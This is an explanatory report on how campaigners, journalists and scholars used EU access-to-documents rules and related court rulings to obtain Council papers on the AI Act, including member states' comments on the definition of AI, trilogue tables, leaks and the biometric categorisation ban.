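# Access requests for Council of the EU documents on the AI Act

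## The right to see Council documents, and the court rulings behind it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on its text. National officials in the Council rewrote much of the proposal, mostly in meetings closed to the public. On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted the Council's "general approach", the version they would take into negotiations with Parliament. Anyone who wants to know which government asked for which change needs the papers from the closed meetings.

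EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Since 2021, campaigners, lawyers, academics and journalists have used it to request documents on the AI Act, some through AsktheEU.org, a website that forwards requests to EU institutions and publishes the correspondence. Applicants and officials both rely on a small set of court rulings. None concerned AI, but they establish what the Council must show before it may withhold a negotiating document.

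### From working party to trilogue

A working party of national officials examines a proposal first. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The member state that holds the Council's six-month Presidency chairs the meetings, collects written comments from the national delegations and redrafts the text. The proposal then goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, which prepares the ministers' decisions and approves negotiating mandates.

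Once it has a mandate, the Presidency meets negotiators from Parliament and the Commission in trilogues. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court of the EU described trilogues as informal meetings behind closed doors and said that Parliament and the Council mostly adopt the results without substantial amendment. Parliament told the court that 70 to 80% of EU legislative acts came about this way.

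The papers differ from stage to stage. Delegations' comments usually circulate as "working documents", or WK documents. The Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of experts on migration, refugee and criminal law, traces the present use of this label to 2015 in *'Working Documents' and transparency of the legislative process in the Council* (2025). That year, the Council opened an online portal for delegates and put all its informal papers into this one category. The seven WK papers in dispute before the EU's General Court in *De Capitani v Council* (2023) included tables of amendments proposed by national delegations, Presidency notes on faulty cross-references, and an invitation to a meeting.

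Formal papers, such as notes to Coreper, carry an ST number and are listed individually in the Council's public register. Many are marked LIMITE, which restricts distribution but is not a secrecy classification. Readers can see in the register that a LIMITE document exists and can request it. In trilogues, negotiators use a four-column document. The first three columns contain the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position. The fourth contains the provisional compromise, so it is the column applicants most want and the one institutions most often try to withhold.

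### How a request proceeds

Applicants write to the General Secretariat, the Council's permanent staff, and do not have to give reasons for their request. The General Secretariat registers a message the same day if it arrives before 5 pm on a working day, and otherwise on the next working day, according to its automatic reply in the AsktheEU.org thread *List WK documents (Feb16th until March 06th 2023)*. It then has 15 working days to answer. Article 7(3) of the regulation allows it 15 more in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very large number of documents, if it tells the applicant in advance and explains why.

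When a document comes from a third party, Article 4(4) also requires staff to consult that party, unless it is clear from the start whether to release the document. Under Article 4(5), a member state may ask an institution not to release a document originating from that state without its prior agreement. Institutions also consult one another. Parliament asked the Council and the Commission for their views before it refused access to the trilogue tables at issue in the 2018 case.

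If an exception covers only some passages, the institution must release the rest, usually as a document with the exempt lines blacked out. This is called partial access. An applicant who is refused or gets a redacted document has 15 working days to make a confirmatory application, which asks the Council itself to look again. After a second refusal, the applicant can sue in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. Either side can appeal the General Court's judgment to the Court of Justice. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration and can recommend release but cannot order it.

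In 2021 the Council received 2,083 initial requests on all subjects, according to its *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2022). Staff took an average of 17 working days to answer and extended the deadline in 29.9% of cases. Applicants made only 44 confirmatory applications, or appeals. The Council extended the deadline for 43 of these and took an average of 33 working days to answer. It released 59 documents in full and 54 in part, and upheld its refusal to release 97. Appeals were rare partly because the Council had released 83.3% of the documents in full at the initial stage. But that figure covers all subjects and documents of every age, so it is a poor guide to how the Council handles requests about a law still under negotiation.

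The dispute in *De Capitani v Council* is a better guide. On 15 October 2020 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official who has brought several of these cases, asked for working-party papers on a bill about the tax transparency of multinational companies. The Council released seven papers on 10 November and withheld seven. He made a confirmatory application on 25 November, and the Council refused again on 14 January 2021. The Council fixed its negotiating position on 3 March and reached a deal in trilogue on 1 June. It sent him the seven withheld papers on 14 June, after he had sued.

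The Council then argued that the lawsuit had lost its purpose. The General Court of the EU disagreed, because De Capitani had wanted the papers in time to inform a public debate before the Council took its position. He won in January 2023, 27 months after his request. An institution that wrongly refuses a request still gains time, and the applicant may get the documents too late to use them.

### What the Council has to show

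Article 4 of the regulation contains the grounds for refusal. Two of them recur in requests about draft laws.

Article 4(3) protects the decision-making process. While a decision is pending, an institution must refuse access to an internal document, or one it has received, if disclosure "would seriously undermine" that process, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. After the decision, the exception covers only opinions for internal use in deliberations and preliminary consultations. The courts read "seriously" to mean a substantial impact, and they require the institution to explain how access to the particular document would specifically and actually cause that harm. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The General Court of the EU said in 2018 that an institution need not prove that the harm will occur, but its decision to refuse access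 must contain "tangible elements" from which a reader could infer the risk. If the institution relies on outside pressure to justify refusal, it must establish with certainty that the pressure is real.

Article 4(2) protects legal advice, among other things. In *Sweden and Turco v. Council of the European Union* (2008), the Court of Justice of the EU set out three steps for applying this protection. The Council must first check which parts of the document, if any, are legal advice, and it cannot rely on the document's heading alone. It must then ask whether releasing those parts would harm its interest in receiving "frank, objective and comprehensive advice". If so, it must ask whether an overriding public interest calls for release.

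Both grounds are subject to the same public-interest override, but the institution must show that disclosure would cause harm before the public interest is weighed against it. In its 2021 refusal to De Capitani, the Council argued that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh its need for protection, and the court found that it had combined two separate steps. In both De Capitani cases, the judges annulled the refusals because they found no adequately explained harm, so they did not need to weigh the public interest.

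### The Council's case for room to negotiate

The Council's best argument is that disclosure can make it harder for governments to reach agreement. It put the argument most fully in Council v Access Info Europe, which ended in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber), 17 October 2013* (2013). The Council said that officials in a working party often speak before their government has a settled view, and that their early remarks are exploratory. If the public knew which country had made each remark, it argued, delegations would keep quiet until they had instructions from their capitals and would find it harder to retreat from a published position, making negotiations less flexible. According to Access Info Europe, the Madrid transparency group that had brought the case, France's lawyer told the judges that openness would permit "targeted lobbying", and Spain's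 said that visible concessions would be a "sign of weakness".

The Council has made the lobbying argument more forcefully for laws about technology companies. In 2021 it refused full access to 23 documents containing member states' first comments and questions on the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. It argued that full disclosure could lead to "unprecedented lobbying" by those platforms. The Ombudsman recommended full release in March 2022, according to the Council's annual report. The European Ombudsman also notes a related argument, from a file about the same kind of company, that the documents would show outsiders where governments agreed and disagreed, and therefore which ones to lobby. The same reasoning could easily be applied to the AI Act, which several of the same companies had strong reasons to lobby on.

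None of this is silly. The trouble, in court, has been evidence.

In December 2008, Access Info Europe asked the Council for a note listing amendments that member states had proposed to the access regulation itself. The Council released the proposals but removed the names of the four delegations that had made them. The General Court annulled that decision in 2011. It reasoned that those who propose changes to a law must answer for them in public, and that the public is perfectly able to understand that a government may later move away from its opening proposal. It also held that the early stage of the talks did not by itself justify secrecy, because Article 4(3) does not distinguish between stages.

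Unusually, the Council could point to an actual disclosure, because the organisation Statewatch had put the complete note online, without authorisation, on the day officials wrote it. The Council said that discussion had then become less candid, that member states had hardened their positions, and that the file had stalled. The General Court thought that the Lisbon Treaty, the European elections and a change of Commission could explain the delay. It also took a later proposal to restrict access as a sign that delegations had not been deterred. The Council answered that the Commission, not a member state, had made this proposal. The Court of Justice of the EU had no power to reopen such findings of fact on appeal, and it dismissed the appeal. The ruling therefore establishes that delegations' names are part of the document and that the Council must demonstrate a risk to remove them, but not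 that naming delegations is harmless.

After the leak, the working party's reports stopped naming countries and referred instead to "a certain number of delegations". The Council blamed the leak, while the General Court thought Access Info's lawsuit could equally explain the change. In either case, officials responded to exposure by writing less down, which should bother supporters of openness too.

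### The fourth column and the working-party papers

The next two rulings applied the same standard to trilogues and working parties. In 2015 De Capitani asked Parliament for the multi-column tables from ongoing trilogues in justice and home affairs. Parliament found seven, released five in full and withheld the fourth column of the other two, both on a law about the police agency Europol. The Council and the Commission joined the case on Parliament's side and asked for a general presumption that the fourth column stays confidential during negotiations, which would let an institution refuse access without examining each table.

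The General Court of the EU declined to apply a general presumption against disclosure. The Court of Justice had accepted such presumptions only for files in administrative or judicial proceedings, never for legislation. The General Court then rejected each of Parliament's reasons for refusing access. It held that police cooperation was not sensitive in itself, since otherwise a whole field of law would escape scrutiny. Public pressure on negotiators was part of democratic life, and the file contained no evidence of more pressure than any legislator should expect. Negotiators also had "space to think", because they could talk freely before anyone entered a compromise in the table. The refusal was temporary, but this did not justify it. According to De Capitani's uncontested figure, trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average, and their results were then mostly adopted unchanged. The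 judges had also read the two withheld columns and found ordinary drafting and a number of empty boxes.

De Capitani's victory concerned access on request and gave nobody a right to follow a trilogue as it happened. The court also rejected his claim that institutions have no discretion, holding that they may still refuse access "in duly justified cases". The Ombudsman has since accepted redactions in one trilogue file, on vehicle emissions, where the Council had not shared the contested column with Parliament.

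In the 2023 case the Council argued that this reasoning did not apply to working parties, because their papers were technical, were written by officials, and had no political implications until they reached Coreper. The General Court of the EU replied that the regulation has no exception for technical documents, that these papers contained proposed legal text, and that the officials in working parties speak for their governments. The court rejected the Council's other reasons because they lacked detail. The Council had called the subject politically "highly sensitive" without identifying a sensitive passage. It had also cited difficult negotiations, which could be said of almost any bill, and a loss of mutual trust, for which it offered no evidence. The court held that wide public interest in corporate tax was a reason for giving more access, not for refusing it.

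The court rejected De Capitani's argument that, since the Lisbon Treaty, Article 4(3) could no longer apply to legislative documents. Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden supported his case, but the court held that the treaties allow limits on access to legislative papers as well. The Council can therefore still rely on Article 4(3) against later applicants, but whether a refusal is lawful depends on the reasons given. In October 2025 the General Court reaffirmed the strict standard for WK papers in case T-590/23, which is the subject of a UCLouvain case note, *CJEU, 29 October 2025, De Capitani v. Council of the European Union*.

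The 2023 judgment came on 25 January, seven weeks after ministers had adopted their general approach on the AI Act. Applicants who asked for national comments while the working party was still redrafting the Act could rely on the 2013 and 2018 rulings, but had no judgment that dealt directly with WK documents.

### Legal opinions

Releasing legal advice raises a different worry, because a government lawyer who expects publication may write more cautiously, and an unfavourable opinion may later help someone challenge the law in court. In 2002 Maurizio Turco, then a member of the European Parliament, asked for the Council Legal Service's opinion on a directive about the reception of asylum seekers. The Council gave him only the introductory paragraph. A lower court accepted that such opinions generally need to be confidential, but the Court of Justice of the EU overturned its judgment in 2008.

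The Council had feared that publication would cast doubt on the legality of the resulting law. The court answered that doubts come from a lack of information and debate, and that legislators who depart from their lawyers' advice can explain why. The Council also feared that outsiders would put pressure on its lawyers. The court replied that this pressure, rather than publication, would be the threat to frank advice, and that the Council should stop it. The court also changed the test for when a public interest overrides confidentiality. The lower court had required an interest distinct from the general principle of openness, but under *Turco*, citizens' interest in scrutinising the basis of a law can be enough. The regulation therefore requires, in principle, disclosure of Legal Service opinions on draft laws. The Council may still withhold an opinion that is particularly sensitive or whose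 scope reaches well beyond the bill, if it gives detailed reasons.

In 2018, Laurent Pech, a law professor, asked the Council for a legal opinion on a plan to tie EU money to respect for the rule of law, and received only part of it. The Council called the opinion sensitive because the negotiations were contentious and litigation was likely. On 8 June 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in Council v Pech (*Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber)*, 2023) that sensitivity depends on what the opinion contains. A routine analysis of EU law does not become sensitive just because the bill is controversial. It also does not have an especially wide scope just because its reasoning might be useful for other bills, since that is true of almost any legal analysis.

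The court added that Article 4(3) applies "all the more strictly" to legislative documents, and refused to treat the Legal Service as a technical body separate from the legislators. It also held the Council to the reasons it had given in 2019. The Council could not justify its earlier refusal with later events, such as the legal challenges that followed the new law's adoption.

### The 2020 transparency policy and the papers outside it

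These rulings all concern documents that someone requested, but under Article 12 of the regulation, institutions should also make legislative documents directly accessible, subject to the exceptions. The Council began to review its practice after the first De Capitani judgment, which it cited as one of its reasons in a 2018 paper hosted by the German transparency website FragDenStaat. Finland's Presidency piloted a new practice, and Coreper made it permanent without discussion on 14 July 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises its new transparency policy*.

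Under the policy set out in the Council of the EU's *Strengthening legislative transparency* (2020), the Council issues as public documents the Commission's proposal, working-party agendas that include legislative files and, unless a delegation objects, progress reports to Coreper. The General Secretariat publishes other papers later. In 2021, the policy's first full year, the Council published the final outcome of negotiations in all 53 files concerned, after Coreper had endorsed it. By its own count, 86% of that year's legislative documents were fully public.

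That percentage covers formal documents only. The Meijers Committee objects that WK documents, which record much of the bargaining, are neither included in the count nor normally published. The register does not list them individually. Instead, working parties publish lists, often months later, of the WK papers they have circulated, and the contents of some lists are not public. From these lists the committee estimated that the Council produced 14,981 WK documents in 2020, compared with 22,375 formal documents in the register that year. It counted 6,661 WK documents for the second half of 2024. The Council publishes no better figures, but these are rough and include many papers unrelated to legislation.

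Applicants have to know that a document exists to request it, but the list that would reveal a working party's WK papers may not yet have been published while the working party is discussing the text. The committee considers this a breach of the duty to enter documents in the register "without delay". It also finds that the Council has no criteria for choosing the WK label over the ST one, so officials can place a legislative paper outside routine publication without giving a reason. LIMITE papers do appear in the register, but the committee's figures show that 932 of the 2,139 legislative LIMITE papers from 2022, the year of the general approach on the AI Act, had not become public.

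The committee also complains that the Council keeps using arguments that the courts have already rejected. The Council probably knew about the rulings, because its Legal Service reported the Access Info Europe defeat to Coreper within five weeks (Council of the EU, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-280/11 P*, 2013) and the first Pech ruling within about two (Council of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in case T-252/19 Laurent Pech v. Council*, 2021). The Pech note is a LIMITE document, which the Council later opened in part. The committee wants a report on what the Council changes after each defeat. It also asks for annual figures on WK documents, an individual register entry for each, criteria for using the WK label, and a short justification whenever officials apply it. It accepts that governments need space for political negotiation, but argues that the exceptions in the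 regulation already provide it.

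## Member states' comments on the draft Act, 2021 and 2022

Slovenia, which then held the Council Presidency, gave delegations until 26 October 2021 to comment in writing on Articles 1 to 29 and Annexes I to IV of the draft AI Act. The General Secretariat circulated the comments as WK papers, one country at a time, and then combined them in tables beside the Commission's text. In January 2022 the Council released part of the main table. Ministers did not adopt their general approach until that December, so outsiders could read what many governments wanted while the Council was still working out its position.

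### How the papers became public

Statewatch, the civil-liberties group that had put the Access Info note online in 2008, this time requested documents under the access regulation. It says on a web page that its request obtained Commission presentations to the Council, including slides on technical standards, on the Act's governance, and on migration, asylum and border management. The page also has comments by Portugal, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovakia, dated 3 and 8 November 2021, and Presidency papers on justice and policing. One of these papers records that justice ministers wanted more work on which uses of AI in their field should count as "high risk".

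The presentations were released in response to an access request, but Statewatch does not say whether the five governments' comments came through the same request. It also does not give the request's wording or say what the Council withheld and why.

The main table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), combines comments from 17 member states and is dated 18 November 2021. It is numbered WK 14060/2021, and only the number distinguishes it from the other WK papers on the Act, which share its title. A stamp on the cover reads "partially accessible to the public" and gives the date 25 January 2022, but does not show who requested access. The news publisher Table.Media hosts this copy, along with a smaller table of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France.

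The Council replaced the text it withheld with the word DELETED. The deletions vary more by country than by subject. The cover names Bulgaria and Italy, but no text from either appears in the general remarks or the comments on Articles 1 to 3. Each row lists governments in the same order as the cover, and blocks of deleted text appear where these two countries' remarks would be. The Council deleted less of France's text. One deletion comes straight after a sentence on military AI in France's redraft of a recital, and another, judging by its position, covers French remarks on the article that excludes military systems.

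The table does not give reasons for withholding comments. The exception for the decision-making process is a likely ground, since the Council of the EU relied on it alone 223 times when refusing first requests in one year, more often than on any other. But that exception does not explain why the Council could release Denmark's comments on a given article but not Bulgaria's. Perhaps officials consulted the governments and some objected, as Article 4(5) of the access regulation allows. The gaps in France's comments may have a different explanation, because the regulation also protects defence and public security.

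The Council of the EU circulated Bulgaria's comments on 3 November 2021 as WK 13176/2021. Statewatch's copy has text at four places where the table has a gap, so readers can check the Bulgarian deletions. Bulgaria welcomed the proposal and thanked the Commission for its presentations. It wanted the Act to state that it does not cover AI systems developed in the EU whose output is used only outside the EU, to avoid affecting software exports. It also expected an explicit exception for public security and offered its own definition of AI.

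It is hard to see how disclosing any of this could seriously undermine a negotiation. The General Court later treated such comments as part of ordinary lawmaking, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council must grant access on request to documents*. In the Access Info case the Council had redacted the names and released the proposals, but here it left the names on the cover and redacted some of the proposals.

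The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), numbered WK 2038/2022 and dated 11 February 2022, covers the rest of the Act, with comments from 21 member states on Articles 30 to 85. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, hosts a copy. The evidence does not establish whether the Council released the document or somebody leaked it. Its cover has the LIMITE marking and no release stamp, but the missing stamp proves little, because the Council hosts Denmark's comments of November 2021 on its own server and their cover has no stamp either.

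Germany appears in none of these tables. The law firm Taylor Wessing hosts a later Council of the EU paper with German comments, dated 19 September 2022, but does not say how it obtained the paper.

The public could therefore see a paper only if someone requested or posted it. In T-590/23, the Council and France argued that the contested refusal had not dealt with the separate question of whether the Council should publish WK papers without a request, according to the court's *Report for the Hearing* (2025).

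In December 2021 Margarida da Silva (2021) asked the Council through AsktheEU.org for all input on the AI Act from EU agencies and their networks since January 2020, including position papers, correspondence and minutes of meetings. In the released table, Slovakia proposed inviting one such agency, the Fundamental Rights Agency, to study the limits of law enforcement in cyberspace. The General Secretariat answered da Silva with an attached letter. The thread's visible text does not show whether the Secretariat released anything or what the agencies told the Council.

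### Comparing governments on the definition of AI

The definition of an "AI system" determines which software the Act can apply to, and Denmark wanted governments to agree on it before they settled the rest of the text.

Article 3(1) of the Commission's draft defined an AI system as software developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I. The software also had to be able to pursue goals set by humans by producing outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Annex I covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. Article 4 would have let the Commission update the list through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law.

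Nearly every government whose comments are visible thought this definition too broad. Austria wrote that it would classify almost any modern software code as AI. Belgium pointed out that randomised controlled trials in medicine use statistical methods, though few people would call them AI. Sweden worried that the definition, combined with the draft's list of high-risk uses, would put heavy duties on simple police information systems that follow fixed rules written by people. In the smaller table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland feared that the Act would cover ordinary automated processes.

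In comments that the Council of the EU circulated as WK 13348/2021, Portugal pointed out that the draft Act's definition of AI was circular. The Act defined AI as software made with the techniques listed in Annex I, which was itself titled "Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches". The title therefore could not limit "logic-based approaches", one of the listed items, to those used in AI. Portugal concluded that the result was "absurdly vague" and covered practically every computational technique.

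Governments disagreed more about how to change the definition of AI. Portugal, Czechia and Bulgaria wanted to build on wording from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had advised the Commission. One version describes systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve goals. Denmark proposed keeping the Commission's structure and adding "a level of autonomy". It also wanted a recital excluding software that only applies codified rules.

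Poland wanted to remove statistical techniques from the definition of AI, and Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system that used only those techniques. Estonia wanted to go further and keep only the more complex kinds of machine learning. Spain objected that "software" was too narrow a term, since future AI might depend on new kinds of hardware, and proposed "machine-based system" instead.

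Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* reports that the general approach kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so it dropped the separate category of statistical methods. The general approach also required elements of autonomy and removed Annex I. Poland and Denmark therefore got much of what they had asked for, but Estonia did not, because the definition still covered logic-based systems. The text also left out the expert group's phrase about "intelligent behaviour".

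The papers show that many governments pressed for a narrower definition, for different reasons. A match between a comment and the final text does not prove that the comment caused the change, especially when so many governments made the same complaint.

The comments also point to further documents, because they show that two governments had sought legal advice. Denmark wanted the Council Legal Service to say whether the definition was a "non-essential element", the only kind EU law allows delegated acts to change. Slovakia asked for an opinion on the Act's legal basis and on the same delegated powers. Anyone reading the table could ask whether the lawyers had given this advice.

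### What readers drew from the papers

Early public analysis relied mostly on the Presidency's compromise texts, which show how the draft was changing but rarely which government wanted the change. EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, from early 2022, objected that the Slovenian Presidency's draft excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for national security, but credited it with extending the ban on social scoring to private companies. It could report only "some indications" that member states disliked the strong role the Commission had given itself.

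The released table identifies the member states behind the comments in both disputes, so a campaigner could take a complaint about the Council to a particular ministry. Czechia, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, Spain and Sweden all asked to exclude national security, some in nearly identical words, and France also wanted the exclusion made explicit. But Malta questioned even the military exemption and wanted any exemption to follow a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment. On the Commission's role, the Netherlands asked for member states to have more say over changes to the lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses.

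On 29 November 2021, the day the Presidency circulated its compromise to delegations, Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the text widened the purposes for which police could use live facial recognition and similar systems in public. Statewatch knew of comments already circulating in the Council, so it could add that the change was in line with them. In February 2022, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported French proposals to give users of high-risk systems information about how those systems work.

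Scholars also compared successive versions of the law. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* examined the Council's amendments on biometric recognition. Smiljanic and Block's *AI Act Synopsis* (2023) compared the Council's text with the Commission's and Parliament's. Such comparisons can show what changed, but not which government was behind the change.

Because the national comments name their authors, readers can compare them for shared wording, though few seem to have done so. Czechia and Belgium both proposed to exempt "research activites in relation to AI", with the same spelling mistake. Czechia and Sweden used almost the same words to describe the simple information systems they wanted to leave out. The delegations may have shared drafts or worked from a common text by someone else, and a reader interested in lobbying would want to know which.

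### The negotiations after the release

Many of the comments were provisional, which supports one part of the Council's case for secrecy. Denmark and Slovakia entered scrutiny reservations because they were still examining the proposal. Finland warned that it had no official position yet, and the Netherlands noted that its government had resigned. But delegations included these warnings in their comments, so a reader of the released table can see that the positions might change.

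The Council released the table eight weeks after Slovenia presented its redraft of Articles 1 to 7 on 30 November 2021, too late for anyone to use it before the first rewrite of the definition. Talks on the following articles were still at an early stage, and the Council's own drafters were still relying on the comments. Delegations had discussed the Slovenian text on 11 January 2022, and the French Presidency then used the autumn's written comments to redraft Articles 8 to 29, according to the Council of the EU (2022) in document 8576/22.

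The talks continued through 2022. According to the introduction to the fourth compromise text (Council of the EU, 2022), France presented a complete compromise on 17 June, and the Czech Presidency held a policy debate on 5 July before preparing the next draft. Ministers adopted the general approach in December. Governments also continued to submit written comments under their own names. The Council circulated comments from Estonia in April 2022 and from the Netherlands in October, and both sets are now on its server.

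This is decent evidence that releasing national comments during a negotiation need not seriously undermine it, but weaker evidence that release does no harm. The Council had withheld some passages, which may have come from the governments with the most to lose from publicity. Delegations may also have put less in writing, as officials did after the 2008 leak. The papers also don't show whether companies used the table to choose which governments to lobby, although it would have helped them do so.

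The January table left out Bulgaria's comments on the opening articles. Bulgaria continued to comment in writing, and the paper that the Council of the EU circulated on its behalf on 5 September 2022 is now on the Council's server.

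## The trilogue tables and the leaks, 2022 to January 2024

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission held their first trilogue on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament voted on its position. They reached a political deal in early December. During those six months, the trilogue table was the best record of what the institutions had agreed and what they were still arguing about. Three applicants used AsktheEU.org to request it from Parliament, which had lost the 2018 case about such tables.

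### Asking Parliament for the table

Duffy (2022), in *4CT 2022/0303(COD) Ai Act*, made the first request in October 2022 on behalf of LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying. Duffy asked for the current table and cited the 2018 judgment. The request was too early, since trilogues were still eight months away, and its procedure number belonged to a different bill, the AI Liability Directive. Duffy admitted to having "mixed something up" and withdrew the request.

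In *Three column AI Act*, Schmalenberger (2023) asked Parliament for the trilogue text eight days after the first meeting. Parliament confused the AI Act with the AI Liability Directive and replied that talks on the directive had not begun. After he corrected it, Parliament directed him to the web page of its internal market committee, where it had published the four-column document.

Bram Vranken works for Corporate Europe Observatory, which researches corporate lobbying. In *Trilogue AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), he asked Parliament for the "latest" four-column document and the draft agenda. Parliament registered the request on 19 July 2023, the day after the second trilogue. It pointed him to the same committee page, where the table was dated 23 June, and closed the request. It listed several other links, but none was labelled as an agenda.

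The June table was probably out of date by then. On 10 July the Spanish Presidency had sent delegations a newer one in document 11320/1/23 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Its fourth column had draft agreements on about 30 articles. The Presidency marked a row green if negotiators had provisionally agreed it at technical level, and yellow if Parliament still had final checks to make. Parliament's negotiators must therefore have known the agreed wording, but Parliament's reply to Vranken mentioned no later version.

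The Council did make some later tables public during the talks. Holistic AI's *Council of the European Union Publishes Key Priorities* (2023), a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, reported on 9 August that the Council had released a partially redacted paper. The articles it lists match those in the July note. Parliament's online progress page for October 2023, which describes the negotiations as "on-going", links to the Council note of 25 September, with the table for the third trilogue. This evidence is weaker because the page's footer is dated December 2024, and someone may have added the link later.

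The press got the July paper sooner. Agence Europe obtained a copy and reported on it in *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* a few days before the second trilogue. Table.Media hosts a copy that shows the Presidency's questions to governments about possible concessions. Holistic AI does not specify what the Council redacted before releasing the paper, but these questions are the most likely candidates.

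Joana Triana asked the Council itself for member states' negotiating positions on the Act. The General Secretariat replied on 17 July 2023 with an attached letter, but it is unclear from the covering message whether the Secretariat released any documents. None of these four threads shows the Council refusing access to a trilogue table, but the three applicants who wanted one had not asked the Council.

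### The fifth column

On 24 November 2023, twelve days before the final trilogue, the Presidency sent ambassadors note ST 15688/23. The note has the same title as the July paper, covers roughly the first half of the Act, and adds a fifth column to the usual table. This column, headed "Presidency", contains compromises that the Presidency wanted permission to offer on points still in dispute.

The table comes with six questions to ambassadors that openly describe the bargaining. Parliament wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. In July the Presidency had suggested limiting this duty to the public sector. By November it thought some form of assessment "absolutely necessary" for a deal, and proposed a "light version" that would also cover private companies providing services of general interest. On another article, it proposed that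 the Council keep an exemption for public security in return for letting the Commission check how authorities used it.

Four days later, a second note listed six places where the Council disagreed with Parliament about how the Commission should make detailed rules. The Council preferred implementing acts, which give governments more influence, to delegated acts. The Presidency told ambassadors that it intended to "insist" on implementing acts, and in the same paragraph asked which of the six they could give up. Anyone on Parliament's side who read this would have known that the Council's position was negotiable.

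This argument for secrecy is better than most of those the Council has lost with in court, because it identifies who would use the information and how. The European Ombudsman accepted it in the vehicle-emissions case (*Decision on the Council of the EU's refusal*, October 2021). An applicant had asked for all trilogue documents on the bill. The Council released one in full and six in part, removing passages from the fourth columns of those six. The Ombudsman's staff read the originals and found that the removed passages contained the Council's red lines, its possible compromises and instructions to the Presidency on when to offer them. The Council had not shown these passages to Parliament.

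The inquiry also found three tables that the Council had shared with Parliament but had not identified in its answer to the applicant. The Ombudsman proposed releasing them, and the Council agreed. She reasoned that the public should have access to whatever the institutions have presented to each other in negotiations. In her view, the Council could withhold its private strategy on a point until negotiators reached a provisional compromise on it, but should, in principle, release the strategy after that.

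The applicant objected that the Council had no concrete evidence of harm, and that in 2018 it had released six trilogue tables on a contentious copyright law while talks were still under way. The Ombudsman replied that, as she understood it, the two sides had already shared those tables. The applicant also pointed out that the Netherlands and Sweden had questioned the Council's reasoning, and that Parliament had already released the three missing tables on request.

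Under this reasoning, the Council would have to release the green rows of ST 15688/23 at once but could withhold the questions and most of the fifth column. That division seems sensible, but no court has ruled on it in these cases, and the 2018 judgment concerned tables that Parliament already held.

Time is a bigger problem for applicants. If someone had requested the note on the day the Presidency issued it, the General Secretariat would have had until 15 December to answer. The last trilogue opened on 6 December and produced a deal that week. In such a fast negotiation, permission to withhold strategy "until a compromise" lets the Council withhold it until the talks end, and even a shared text can be out of date before an answer is due. The note is now on the Council's server, still marked LIMITE, but the copy does not show when the Council released it.

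The July leak is a partial test of whether disclosure causes the harm that was feared. Agence Europe had the Presidency's list of possible concessions before the second trilogue, and negotiators still settled most of the chapter on innovation at that meeting. But innovation was one of the easier subjects, and the outcome does not show whether the Council conceded more than it would have without the leak.

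### The ban on biometric categorisation

Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their physical or behavioural features, such as guessing someone's religion from a photograph. Parliament wanted to ban systems that do this for sensitive characteristics. The Council's general approach contained no such ban, so accepting any version of it would be a concession by the Council.

The Presidency put a narrow ban in the fifth column of the trilogue table on 24 November. In December, Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, published another version, which the Council had presented during the trilogue under the heading "Prohibitions – final deal". The article does not explain how the site got the text.

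| Version | Characteristics covered by the ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Any sensitive or protected characteristic | Approved therapy, with consent |
| Presidency proposal, 24 November 2023 | Political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual life or orientation | Characteristics linked to a specific crime or threat; approved therapy, with consent |
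| Council text from the December trilogue | The November list and race | Characteristics directly linked to a specific crime or threat, if the data are necessary to establish the link |
| Adopted Act, Article 5(1)(g) | The November list and race | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |

Henning reported that the Council wanted to categorise people by race, among other things. The December text would indeed have allowed that where race had a direct link with a crime. But it also extended the ban to cover race, whereas the November proposal would only have classed sorting people by race as high-risk. The Council had also tightened the exception by requiring a "direct" link. However, it had dropped the November proposal's ban on putting these systems on the market and now banned only their use.

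The leaked text alone does not show these changes. It is a list of demands, but two weeks earlier the Presidency had been proposing something weaker on race.

Campaigners knew about the demands before the talks ended. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act drama*, a press release issued after more than 20 hours of negotiation, attacked governments for wanting AI that categorises people by sexual preference. It did not quote a document. By the Ombudsman's standard, the public was entitled to the Council's text once the Council had presented it in the talks, but an access request could not have produced it in time.

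Henning took the first reports of the deal to suggest that Parliament had won on categorisation, but the adopted Act is less clear-cut. Its ban covers race and the other listed characteristics, and applies to selling the systems as well as using them. However, both Council versions required a link with a crime for the law enforcement exception, and the adopted Act does not. The exception might cover only the sorting of data that police already hold, or it might allow much more.

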